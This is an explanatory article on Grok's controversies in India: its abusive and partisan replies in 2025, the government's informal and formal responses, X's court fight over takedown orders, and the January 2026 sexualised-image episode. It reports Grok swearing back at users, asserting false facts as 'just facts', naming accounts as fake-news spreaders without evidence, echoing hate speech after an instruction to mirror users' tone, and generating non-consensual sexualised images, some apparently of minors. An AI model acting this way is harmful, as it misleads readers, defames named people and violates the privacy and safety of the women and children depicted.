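# Grok in India: the controversies of 2025 and 2026 and the government's responses

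## What did Grok say in India in March 2025?

Grok is a chatbot that runs on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers by predicting which words come next. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in November 2023 and built it into the social network X, formerly Twitter, which Musk had bought a year earlier. Grok also has its own app. xAI bought X at the end of March 2025, about two weeks after the uproar in India began, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026). The AI business took the name SpaceXAI that July (Gizmodo, 2026), and in October Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

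Unlike most chatbots, which answer one person in private, Grok can answer publicly on X. A user can write "@grok" in a post to get a reply in the same thread, where anyone can read or dispute it. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 of these exchanges between August and November 2025 for *Grok in the Wild*. About half of the requests came deep in a thread, and more than a fifth of the exchanges involved checking a fact. Grok answered 62% of requests. Only 2% of requests were in Hindi, but this figure does not measure India's share because Indian users also write in English and in a mixture of the two languages.

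The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for such services in India. It administers the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main law on online services, and writes the rules under it. The Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of others. The standard example is a social network carrying its users' posts. Section 79 conditionally protects intermediaries from liability for what other people put on their services, a protection known as safe harbour.

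To keep that protection, an intermediary must generally not start a transmission itself, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. It must also carry out the due diligence required by the IT Rules of 2021, such as making reasonable efforts to keep unlawful content off the service. Waghre (2025), in *X in India*, paraphrases the central provision, rule 3(1)(b), as specifying what kinds of information intermediaries should ensure users cannot share. An intermediary can lose safe harbour if it neglects these duties or leaves unlawful material up after a court order or government notice about it. The company may then have to answer for a user's post under ordinary law, though losing safe harbour is not itself a conviction. It is disputed whether section 79 applies to sentences that a chatbot composes, because the section concerns other people's content.

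### From Hindi insults to party politics

The episode began in mid-March 2025, when an X account called Toka asked Grok to list its "10 best mutuals" (mutuals are accounts that follow each other). Grok didn't answer at first, and Toka swore at it. Grok then posted ten names with misogynistic insults in Hindi, according to the BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* (2025). Grok later excused this by saying, in the BBC's translation, "I was just having fun, but lost control." The Wire, an Indian news site, quoted a milder Hindi version, which it translated as "I was just having a little fun".

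The response drew two million views, far more than normal. Mei and colleagues found later in the year that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. The Grok posts that most Indians saw in those weeks were therefore a selection of its most startling ones, and any judgement of the bot based on them has to allow for that.

Other users began provoking Grok in the same way. They asked about cricket and Bollywood, and the Delhi police account asked whether it had ever received a traffic ticket. A satirical account then asked who was honest, Prime Minister Narendra Modi, of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), or Rahul Gandhi, of the opposition Congress party. Grok took five minutes to reply, and users called it a coward while they waited, Kapoor (2025) reported in *Unfiltered with Grok* for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. In the reply, which Telangana Today's *Elon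 Musk's Grok* (2025) dates to 15 March, Grok first said it was not afraid of anyone, "Modi or otherwise". It then said that the user had asked for one name and that its answer was Gandhi, "based on public perception trends" and on his having less baggage over transparency. The quoted text doesn't cite a survey for those trends.

Grok also rated Gandhi above Modi on education. When a user joked that two federal investigating agencies would be at Grok's house by morning, the bot replied that it was "not scared of any raids". It repeated that Gandhi had the edge, with degrees from Harvard and Cambridge, and called Modi's claims "sketchy". The reply ended "No bias, just facts!", but it was wrong about Harvard. Gandhi studied there without earning a degree and got his bachelor's from Rollins College in Florida.

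The answers about the BJP were harsher. Grok called Modi a "PR machine" and said he had held only one press conference since taking office in 2014, at which he let his colleague Amit Shah do the talking. In another post it called him India's "most communal politician". In India, "communal" refers to stirring up hostility between religious groups. According to The News Minute's *AI vs BJP*, Grok also wrote that the businessmen Gautam Adani and Mukesh Ambani, both "cozy with Modi", owned major media outlets and that the party's control over the media had increased since 2014. Users also asked about the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP takes its ideology, and about its part in India's freedom movement. When Deutsche Welle asked Grok in April who most threatened Indian democracy, it named the BJP and allies such as the RSS.

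When asked who spread false news, Grok listed mostly right-wing accounts, including the editor of the news agency ANI, the websites OpIndia and Swarajya, and a BJP politician. Neither The News Minute nor The Wire reports that Grok gave any evidence for the list. Another user asked which politicians and channels it would jail for spreading communal hatred. After a second user swore at it for staying silent, Grok replied in Hindi, naming Modi, Shah, two other BJP politicians and three television channels. When the BBC asked who spread the most disinformation on X, Grok called its owner, Musk, "a strong contender".

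BJP supporters responded by asking Grok for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts. Grok supplied names, including a stand-up comedian who, Waghre noted, rarely comments directly on politics. They also asked whether the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee and the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb were "anti-Hindu" or "pro-Muslim", and Grok often disputed the claim. Some users may also have tried to get Grok to apologize publicly for calling them spreaders of fake news. Since Grok would name accounts for either the "anti-Hindu" or the fake-news list on request, both lists partly reflect the categories users gave it.

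Apar Gupta, the founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, attributed the rush of questions to fear. He told Deutsche Welle that people in India are afraid to say some things and feel safer asking a chatbot about them. But asking Grok on X was only partly safe, since the question appears publicly under the asker's account, and by the third week of March the ministry had contacted X about Grok's replies.

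### How far the answers could be trusted

Deutsche Welle's interview with Grok, published on 9 April 2025, is the most useful single test because the broadcaster checked the answers and printed the corrections beside them. It had told Grok to be "brief, accurate and unfiltered", and the word "unfiltered" probably accounts for some of the swearing in the transcript.

When asked whether India's democracy was under threat, Grok said yes and added that India ranked 159th in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, which was correct for 2024. Later in the same conversation, in an answer about free speech, it gave the rank as 150th. That was India's rank in 2022, so the figure may have come from an older article. A language model generates each answer separately, using its training and any search results, and nothing in that process ensures that two answers agree.

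Grok made the other, more serious numerical error when asked whether Hinduism was under threat. It said that persecution claims were overblown and that communal violence had fallen 7% since 2017. Deutsche Welle found that the violence had risen. National crime data showed a fall between 2017 and 2019 and then an increase in 2020, and the Center for Study of Society and Secularism, a research organisation, reported 84% more communal violence in 2024 than in 2023. Deutsche Welle also found that Grok had misread reports about the BJP's loss of seats in 2024. Grok treated the loss as a sign of "cracks" in Indian democracy, but the reports described cracks in the party's popularity or in the opposition's unity.

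Both wrong numbers made the government look better, since a rank of 150th is better than 159th and falling violence would be good news for the party in power. Grok's verdicts on the BJP were hostile, but these errors are evidence against the idea that it was simply making up facts to hurt Modi. An error rate cannot be calculated from the interview because Deutsche Welle printed only six exchanges and left others out for length.

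Gupta's other point was that a chatbot can present a few reports as a general consensus, and its readers may not allow for bias in its choice of sources. This fault is harder to catch than a wrong number. Grok's answer on honesty, which referred to "public perception trends", is an example, as is its Hindi reply on communal hatred, which based its charges on what "research says".

Other chatbots also make factual errors. In May 2026 the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure pools all four chatbots and doesn't measure Grok's accuracy on India.

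### Why Grok answered as it did

Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the technology policy site MediaNama, thought the controversy was overblown. He told the BBC that a model's output reflects its training data, and that Grok reproduces the tone of X, including the abuse, because it was trained on "the entirety of X", not because of ideology. He also told The News Minute that chatbots try to match the tone and expectations of the person asking. This is a separate mechanism, since a model trained on X's slang could still answer a rude question politely if its makers had told it to.

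On the first point, Mei and colleagues confirm that xAI gave Grok data from X both in training and when it writes replies. Their evidence doesn't establish that Grok had "the entirety of X", but the general claim is sound and explains the fluent slang well.

In two exchanges reported in The Wire, Grok described its effect on Indian social media differently to different people, in both tone and substance. When a user asked why their timeline was full of posts about the BJP being in trouble, Grok breezily described the "massive debate" it had sparked. When the site's own writer asked whether Grok knew of its effect on Indian social media, it replied soberly that it was not aware of any specific "meltdown".

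xAI later described a mechanism of this kind itself. On the morning of 8 July 2025 the company noticed that something was wrong with Grok, which had praised Hitler in posts on X, and began to investigate. By 12 July, after a series of experiments, it had traced the failure to an update that had brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones it had retired. They were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in the response, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The effect, xAI wrote, was that Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already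 brought out in a thread, hate speech included, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

In the Toka exchange, a user swore and Grok swore back, which looks like what such instructions would produce. But it is an inference that Grok had these or similar instructions in March, because xAI's account is about July and the company began publishing Grok's instructions only in May 2025.

Joyojeet Pal, who studies political uses of social media at the University of Michigan, told the BBC that the dominant voices on X lean right. If Grok merely echoed them, it should have sided with the BJP. Pal suggested that Grok's larger body of training data probably gives it a more balanced view of the world, often at odds with what X's loudest users say. Varma (2025), in *The AI Bias Against India*, an article in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, also pointed to the training data but saw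 them as a source of bias. He argued that they come overwhelmingly from the West, so the model repeats foreign criticism and neglects Indian sources.

The Deutsche Welle transcript partly supports Varma. Grok relied on Reporters Without Borders, based in Paris, and V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, when discussing the state of democracy. But much criticism of Modi comes from India. In March 2025 the columnist Catherine Thorbecke attributed Grok's answers to the lawyers, activists and reporters whose work was in its training data. Without a breakdown of that data, the dispute between Pal and Varma depends on which sources one considers balanced.

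Pratik Sinha, the founder of the fact-checking site Alt News, gave the BBC a simpler explanation. He said that makers of rival bots program them to give politically correct answers to questions such as whether the BJP or Congress is better, and that Grok seems to lack that filter. Thorbecke typed one of the viral prompts into ChatGPT, which also answered that Gandhi was more honest than Modi. It gave a longer, more measured reply, with links to Indian media praising Modi's integrity, only after she pressed it. One test by one journalist proves little, but it suggests that the missing filter explains Grok's bluntness better than it explains the choice of Gandhi. Grok also answered in public, where thousands of partisans could share its reply.

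### What is known about its political lean

Waghre wrote in March 2025 that statistical analysis was lacking. He thought anecdotes suggested that Grok's answers mostly leaned away from the right, but that it was too early to give the bot an ideological label. More than a year and a half later, nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Grok on Indian politics.

The closest study, *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Grok. It showed each model two sentences that differed only in the name of a party or leader and asked which was more logically plausible, varying the order of the names and running each prompt three times. In the American test, the models made 600 positive associations with the Democrats and 48 with the Republicans. In the Indian test, the BJP drew the most positive associations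 and also the most negative. Associations with Modi were balanced, while those with both of the Gandhis tested were mostly negative. A model's lean on American questions is evidently a poor guide to its lean on Indian ones. The wording of the question also seems to matter a good deal, since ChatGPT had picked Rahul Gandhi when Thorbecke asked it about honesty.

Studies of Grok outside India disagree about its political leaning. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, cites some earlier evaluations that place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. One reason may be that Grok's answers change with the version and the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3, the model behind the Indian episode, and the later Grok 4.3 in 250 conversations each about abortion,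 using simulated users with set political identities. When the user was strongly liberal and Grok took a position, the average score on the study's stance scale was 9.24 for Grok 3 and 4.41 for Grok 4.3. With a moderately liberal user, Grok 3 averaged only 5.05. Each average is based on a few dozen answers, because Grok declined to take a position most of the time.

A later answer also conflicts with the reputation Grok earned in India in March 2025. In April 2026, a user asked Grok whom it would vote for as prime minister if it were an Indian citizen. According to Lokmat Times' *'Data over dynasties'* (2026), Grok chose Modi, citing infrastructure, digital payments and the size of the economy, and summed up its reasons as "data over dynasties". Government supporters could now share Grok's answer, as critics had a year before. The model was newer, and the question was about voting rather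 than honesty, but in both cases a user asked for a single name and Grok gave one.

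## How did the government respond to Grok's language and political answers?

The public learned of the government's response through press reports from 19 to 21 March 2025. None of the reports names the official it quotes, and none cites a public statement by the ministry.

The news agency PTI reported on 19 March that the ministry was "in touch" with X about Grok's Hindi slang and abuse. Its sources, quoted in The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses*, wanted to find out why it was happening and said that X was engaging with them. The same day the television channel CNBC-TV18, also citing unnamed sources, said that the government had contacted X to flag concerns. According to Storyboard18's *MeitY in contact with X over Grok's controversial responses* (2025), which relayed that report, the government had asked X to explain Grok's answers and the data used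 to train it. Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes a post in which Grok also said that the government had asked X about Grok's replies and training data, and added "No shutdown—just scrutiny!" That isn't confirmation from X, because Grok uses posts on X when it writes replies and may have been repeating the news.

The accounts began to diverge on 20 March. Sources told the agency ANI that the ministry had sent no notice and was talking to X and Grok "to understand what law it is violating", according to ThePrint's *Meity has not sent any notice to X or Grok*. That wording assumes a violation, although the officials had not yet identified the law. A PTI source went further and, when asked whether X could be held responsible for what Grok generated, replied, "Prima facie, it seems Yes", meaning on first impression. The source called this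 a "personal view" that still needed legal scrutiny and said a legal view would be firmed up soon. Versions of the PTI story differ in their opening sentences. ThePrint's *X may be held responsible for Grok generated content* says "may be", while The Week's *X responsible for Grok generated content Govt source* says "will be". Both carry the same quotation, which supports only "may be".

Agrawal (2025), in the Hindustan Times article *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses*, reported that by 21 March officials were considering who was responsible: the user who enters the prompt, the company that makes the chatbot, or the intermediary that gives people access to it. Her source, who asked not to be named, confirmed that no formal communication had gone to X. According to The Wire, an official also told the Hindustan Times that users' prompts "are not always visible" in Grok's responses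 and that the ministry needed to see what the user had asked. This was a reasonable concern, since Grok had first sworn in reply to a user who swore at it.

Greater Kashmir's *India may take criminal action against 'Provocative' Queries* (2025) summarises the most alarming report, in which official sources told the Times of India that asking Grok questions that provoke inflammatory answers could lead to criminal action against both the users and the platform. Neither that summary nor The Wire's names an offence. Waghre found it unclear whether the source had raised the possibility unprompted or in answer to a reporter's question. The Wire wrote that the government had "told the platform" it might act against users, which is a stronger claim than an anonymous remark to a newspaper can support.

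No report from those weeks mentions a formal notice to X over Grok. The ministry does not appear to have published the promised legal view, and no user seems to have been prosecuted for prompting Grok. The nearest thing to a legal view came in January 2026, when officials described Grok as a "content creator" during the dispute over sexualised images, according to The Sunday Guardian.

### Profanity or politics

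Officials said they objected to Grok's language. PTI's first sources said the ministry would look into what had led to the abuse. Agrawal's source said the aim was to understand why Grok could produce profanity in Indian languages, including Hindi written in Latin letters. According to The Wire, The Hindu also found that the objections were mainly about profanity.

Critics suspected that the government's real objection was to Grok's political answers. Clarion India's *AI's Grok Under Govt Scanner After X Users Ask Questions* quotes Prashant Bhushan, a Supreme Court lawyer, as saying that the Modi government was "clearly rattled" by Grok's fact-checking. He offered no inside knowledge to support this inference.

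Some reporting gives the suspicion more support. Lokmat Times' *'Mind Your Grok'* (2025) says that Grok came to the government's notice "through the BJP", and that the ministry had noticed both the abusive Hindi and the controversial answers about parties and their leaders, including Modi and Gandhi. If so, the complaint came from the party that the answers had embarrassed most, but the newspaper doesn't say how it knows this. The PTI story about liability describes Grok's answers about politicians as "unpalatable" and recalls the government's action in 2024 over remarks about Modi by Google's Gemini, but it doesn't mention swearing.

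The request for training data could fit either motive, since the data might explain both the slang and the opinions. This evidence suggests that officials knew about the political answers and that at least some officials considered them a problem, but it doesn't show whether the ministry would have contacted X if Grok had said the same things politely. The government's treatment of Google's chatbots is a better guide to that, because it had objected to their answers even though they were polite.

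### The precedents of Bard and Gemini

In November 2023 an answer by Google's chatbot Bard angered people on the Indian right, who saw it as biased against them. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the ministry's junior minister, posted on X that the answer violated rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and provisions of criminal law. He made the same charge against Gemini in February 2024. Asked whether Modi was a fascist, Gemini had answered that he had "been accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterized as fascist", according to The News Minute. The Wire summarized this as Gemini calling Modi a "fascist", omitting that the answer described what others had said about his policies.

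Waghre notes that Chandrasekhar never specified how the answers broke the rule. The rule is about what users share, but Google's own model wrote these answers. Anyone alleging a violation therefore has to explain which kind of forbidden information the answers contained and why a rule about users' content covers them, and Chandrasekhar's posts explained neither.

Google apologised and said its platform was unreliable, according to Worldcrunch. Chandrasekhar was not satisfied. He said that nobody could put a publicly available model "on 'trial'" and that developers would have to "sandbox" such a model, meaning limit access to it.

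Within weeks the ministry turned this position into an advisory. In March 2024 it told platforms to get its permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to "users on the Indian Internet", and to make sure that their systems did not permit bias, discrimination or threats to the integrity of elections. Experts objected that the permission requirement would stifle startups and that terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet" had no uniform definitions, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the status reports that platforms were to submit. It kept the instruction that platforms ensure people don't use AI models to produce content unlawful under rule 3(1)(b).

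ANI's sources said in March 2025 that the ministry's earlier advisories were still valid, so officials could have cited them to accuse X. A minister had also twice alleged a breach over much milder language, but this time officials said they were still looking for the relevant law.

### X's case in the Karnataka High Court

The Grok story broke in the same week as news of a lawsuit by X against the Indian government, and many reports covered the two together. The lawsuit was about government orders to remove users' posts and did not concern Grok. Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court had briefly taken up the case on 17 March, two days before the first reports that the ministry had contacted X about the chatbot.

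The case depends on two sections of the IT Act. Section 69A allows the central government to order the blocking of online content on specified grounds, such as the sovereignty and integrity of India. Rules made in 2009 set out the procedure and its safeguards. Section 79(3)(b) works indirectly, because a company that ignores a government notice can lose safe harbour. In March 2025 companies had 36 hours to comply with such a notice, according to ThePrint.

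According to PTI's source, the government's view was that a platform always has a choice. If it is willing to take responsibility for a user's post, it can leave the post up, face prosecution and defend itself in court. X argued that in practice officials were using the section to issue blocking orders without the safeguards of section 69A. It relied on *Shreya Singhal*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, which it read as allowing blocking only through a court or under section 69A. Both sides describe the same mechanism but disagree about how free the choice is. A company that hosts millions of posts can hardly risk prosecution over each disputed one, so a notice can have much the same effect as an order, even if the law doesn't call it one.

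X also objected to Sahyog (Hindi for "cooperation"), a portal that automatically sends such notices to companies. A cybercrime centre under the Home Ministry set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Many government departments can use it directly. Notices under section 79(3)(b) also targeted posts about fairly ordinary embarrassments. Waghre cites seven orders from the railways since December 2024 over posts about overcrowded trains or vandalism. X asked the court to declare that the section gives no power to order takedowns, invalidate orders already issued under it, and protect the company from being forced to join the portal. Amazon, Google and Meta had shown they were willing to comply with Sahyog, according to *X is taking the Indian government to court over content moderation tools* (Prakash, 2025),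 a commentary for the think tank Chatham House that expected the government to win.

The government initially won when Justice Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment. He read section 79(3)(b) as sufficient authority for officials to issue blocking orders through Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (2026). He called the portal "an instrument of public good", as the law firm AMLEGALS notes, and said social media could not be left in a state of "anarchic freedom", according to Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the free speech right in Article 19 of the constitution, which belongs to Indian citizens, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*.

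X replied that it had a right to raise these concerns regardless of where it was incorporated, since "the voice of our users is at the heart of our platform", as quoted in The Wire's *X to Appeal Karnataka HC Order* (2025). The Leaflet's commentary *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* accused the court of "paying lip service to Article 19's limits". If X, as a foreign company, can't rely on its users' right to speak, the users have to bring their own cases, and they may not know which official asked for a post to come down.

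X appealed on 14 November 2025. It argued among other things that the ruling violated Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law, and exposed users to unchecked executive power. It told the court it had received 29,118 government requests between January and June 2025, according to the news site South First. In March 2026 a two-judge bench asked the government to respond.

On 22 July the Supreme Court paused four cases about Sahyog, two in Karnataka and two in Bombay, while it considered the government's request to transfer them to itself. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* lists X's appeal among them, along with one by DigiPub, an Indian foundation for digital news, and a petition by the comedian Kunal Kamra. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan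 Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on the transfer request. Justice Nagaprasanna's judgment stands for now because the pause applies to the appeals, not to his decision.

X has continued to face pressure elsewhere to join the portal. On 14 August, it asked the High Court of Gujarat to modify a direction to join, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

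### Why the response was mild

Manish Tewari, an opposition Congress MP, doubted that the government had "the gumption" to send X a notice while it was trying to please President Trump through Musk, The News Minute reported. This was plausible, because Musk was then working in Trump's administration and India wanted to negotiate with the US over trade. Musk had met Modi in Washington that February. His satellite internet company, Starlink, had just announced partnerships with India's two largest telecom firms, and his car company, Tesla, could gain from recent cuts in Indian customs duties.

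Prakash, writing about the lawsuit rather than Grok, also thought that Musk's closeness to Trump might soften the consequences for X. But she saw no reason to expect Delhi to treat X "with kid gloves", and she expected it to press its case vigorously. The government went on to defend Sahyog in court and won, and in January 2026 it sent X a formal notice over Grok's sexualised images. Any deference to Musk evidently had limits, but it could still have affected the response in March 2025, when he was in the US government and the complaint was about rude words and opinions.

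A second explanation is that the government held back deliberately. Waghre attributes this view to Kalim Ahmed, who wrote in the magazine Frontline that the lack of a strong response was not necessarily an anomaly. This is compatible with Tewari's explanation, since a government that fears offending Musk may well choose to stay quiet. It could also have wanted to avoid the publicity that a notice would have given Grok's answers.

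Officials themselves cited legal uncertainty, and this explanation has the most direct evidence. ANI, The Hindu and the Hindustan Times all heard from officials who were still trying to establish whether Grok had broken a law or who would be liable. But officials faced the same uncertainty in 2024, and Chandrasekhar still accused Google in public. Legal uncertainty can therefore explain the change in tone only if something else had made officials more careful, such as the embarrassment of withdrawing the first advisory or Chandrasekhar's departure from the ministry. There is no direct evidence for either of these, or for the theory about Musk. Officials probably had no charge ready because of the legal doubt, and they may have been in no hurry to find one because of the political circumstances.

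Waghre objected that the government was openly holding "informal conversations" outside established procedures while possibly threatening individuals for prompting a chatbot. He thought due process and Indian citizens would suffer as the Indian government, the US administration and Musk pursued their own interests. A formal notice identifies a law, and the company can respond to the notice or challenge it in court. When officials hold informal conversations instead, the public cannot tell what they asked for or whether X changed Grok in response.

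The government held that X must follow Indian law like any other platform. PTI's source said the guidelines were in place, companies had to follow them and the courts would make the final decision on blocking. X accepted the general principle and said it was committed to complying with the law. Musk had said in 2023 that he would rather comply with India's strict laws than risk his employees being jailed.

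There is also a case for asking questions before making accusations, and in that respect the ministry's inquiry was fairer to X than Chandrasekhar's posts had been to Google. That case doesn't extend to users, however. The reported threat of criminal action could discourage people from asking Grok about politicians even if no one was prosecuted. Without a named offence, they could not know which questions to avoid.

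## What did the ministry demand over sexualised images in January 2026, and what followed?

In late December 2025 xAI introduced a button that let users modify images with Grok, according to The Wire (2026). Users began replying to photographs on X, mostly of women, asking Grok to remove the person's clothes, put them in a bikini or change their pose. Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread, so an altered picture could appear directly beneath a woman's own post.

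The requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

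The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated a higher figure using a broader definition. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, which implies just over three million in total. Its definition included men and children and covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would fit it. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. CCDH scaled this up to about 23,000, based on the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in the period, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Because the sample contained only 101 such images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

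*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) provides a third count, covering 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the surge. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people looked like women. That is roughly 43% of all images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found for the following week. The definitions differ, but the similarity suggests that Musk's post greatly increased the number of images without much changing what people asked for. None of the three counts shows how many of the users or victims were Indian, or how many of the people shown had consented.

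Grok also posted apologies. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes one that mentioned "lapses in safeguards". In another, posted after a user questioned it, Grok expressed regret for an image it had made on 28 December of two girls it estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. These posts are weak evidence of what xAI knew or was fixing, since a chatbot can apologise just because a user's question invites it to.

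### The complaint and the notice

On 29 December the ministry had already warned all online platforms to review their compliance and act against obscene and other unlawful content or face prosecution, according to The Week's *Act on obscene unlawful content or face consequences* (2025). LexisNexis (2025) noted that it was unclear at the time whether anything specific had prompted this advisory. Officials met X on 31 December but did not resolve their differences, according to Storyboard18 (2026). X reportedly argued that users' prompts produced most of the objectionable content, and that Grok's outputs relied on sources nobody had publicly debunked. The second argument makes sense only for written answers, so the meeting was probably not just about images.

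On 1 January Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of the upper house of parliament, wrote to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. She complained that men were using fake accounts to post women's photographs and prompting Grok to "minimise their clothing and sexualise them", and that they were also targeting women who posted their own pictures. She considered it worse that Grok was "enabling this behaviour" by doing what the men asked, according to extracts from her letter in The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*. She called the practice a breach of women's right to privacy and a crime.

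The ministry sent X a formal notice the next day, which it had not done over Grok's language and political answers in 2025. It followed Chaturvedi's complaint closely but got one detail wrong, writing that users were misusing Grok "to create fake accounts". Grok was making the images, and the accounts belonged to the men who posted the photographs. The ministry also described Grok as "developed by you" in the notice, which it addressed to X's compliance officer in India, although xAI had developed the chatbot.

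Live Law's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) lists five demands from the ministry. The most ambitious was an immediate technical and governance review of how Grok processes prompts, generates answers and handles images, and of its safety guardrails. The review was to ensure that Grok did not generate or promote content that contained nudity or "sexualisation" or was otherwise unlawful. Read literally, that requirement covers far more than the images Chaturvedi complained about, since it makes no exception for consenting adults or for nudes in art.

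X also had to enforce its own terms of service, suspending or terminating offending accounts if necessary, and remove unlawful content Grok had already produced. The removal had to meet the deadlines in the IT Rules and leave evidence intact, since investigators might need it to trace the people behind the accounts.

Fourth, the ministry demanded an action taken report within 72 hours. The report had to describe the safeguards X had adopted or proposed for Grok, the role of its chief compliance officer, and what X had done about offending content, users and accounts. X also had to explain how it would meet its legal duty to report certain crimes to the authorities. Finally, the ministry wanted continuing compliance that it could audit.

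The ministry based these demands mainly on the due diligence duties in the IT Rules. Rules 3(1)(b) and 3(1)(d) deal with preventing and removing unlawful content, and rule 3(2)(b) at the time gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove sexual images of a person. Rule 4(4) concerns automated tools for stopping such material before it spreads, and rule 4(1)(a) requires large platforms to appoint a chief compliance officer.

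The notice also listed crimes for which X might be prosecuted. Sections 66E, 67, 67A and 67B of the IT Act cover violations of bodily privacy, obscene material, sexually explicit material and sexual material involving children. Section 85 extends liability to companies and the people who run them. The ministry also cited the general criminal code and three other laws, on the indecent representation of women, sexual offences against children and publications harmful to young people. It cited section 33 of the criminal procedure code for the duty to report crimes.

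The ministry warned that if X neglected its due diligence, it would lose its safe harbour immunity and its officers could face prosecution. The notice itself didn't remove that immunity. Government sources told PTI that a company in breach of its duties loses immunity when someone files a case in court, according to ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026). The sources added that the immunity belonged to intermediaries such as X and not to Grok, a distinction central to the separate dispute over who is responsible for a chatbot's output.

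The Internet Freedom Foundation questioned the ministry's power to issue the notice, arguing that neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules allows it to issue general compliance directions or advisories, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok’s images* (2026). The demand for a report is the easiest part to defend, because the notice cited a rule that, as Asianet Newsable (2026) summarises it, requires platforms to provide information and action taken reports when asked. The demand for a review of Grok is harder to defend, because a duty to supply information doesn't obviously include a duty to review a product's design. X appears never to have challenged the notice in court on this ground.

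### X's replies

Musk responded on 3 January, and X's safety account repeated his position the next day, saying that anyone who used or prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X also said that it removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary. The statement addressed the ministry's demand for action against users but not its demand for a review of Grok. A person who uploads a fake nude has to make or find it, whereas here Grok made the image and posted it from its own account.

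The report was due on Monday, 5 January. According to *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (Sinha, 2026), X asked for two more days, and the ministry extended the deadline to 5 pm on 7 January. X replied that day but doesn't seem to have published its reply, so the public knows the contents only from officials who spoke anonymously.

X wrote that it respected Indian law and considered India a big market, and it described its policies on misleading posts and non-consensual sexual images. PTI's sources called the reply long and detailed, neither "an eyewash nor defiant", but "certainly not adequate". It gave no figures on takedowns and did not say what X would do to prevent a repeat. In LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026), a senior official similarly said that X insisted it was complying and had taken content down,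 but "they have not given us specifics".

The ministry then sent a second notice. According to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*, officials objected that X had promised to punish users without explaining what technical safeguards would stop Grok from making the images. Storyboard18 reported that the government was considering legal action by 10 January.

On 11 January, government sources told PTI that X had blocked around 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. They also said that X had "accepted its mistake", would comply with Indian law and would not allow obscene imagery in future, according to ThePrint's *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). Both figures and the reported admission come from the government's side. Supreme Court Observer states as fact that X acknowledged its mistake, but X does not seem to have done so in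 any public statement.

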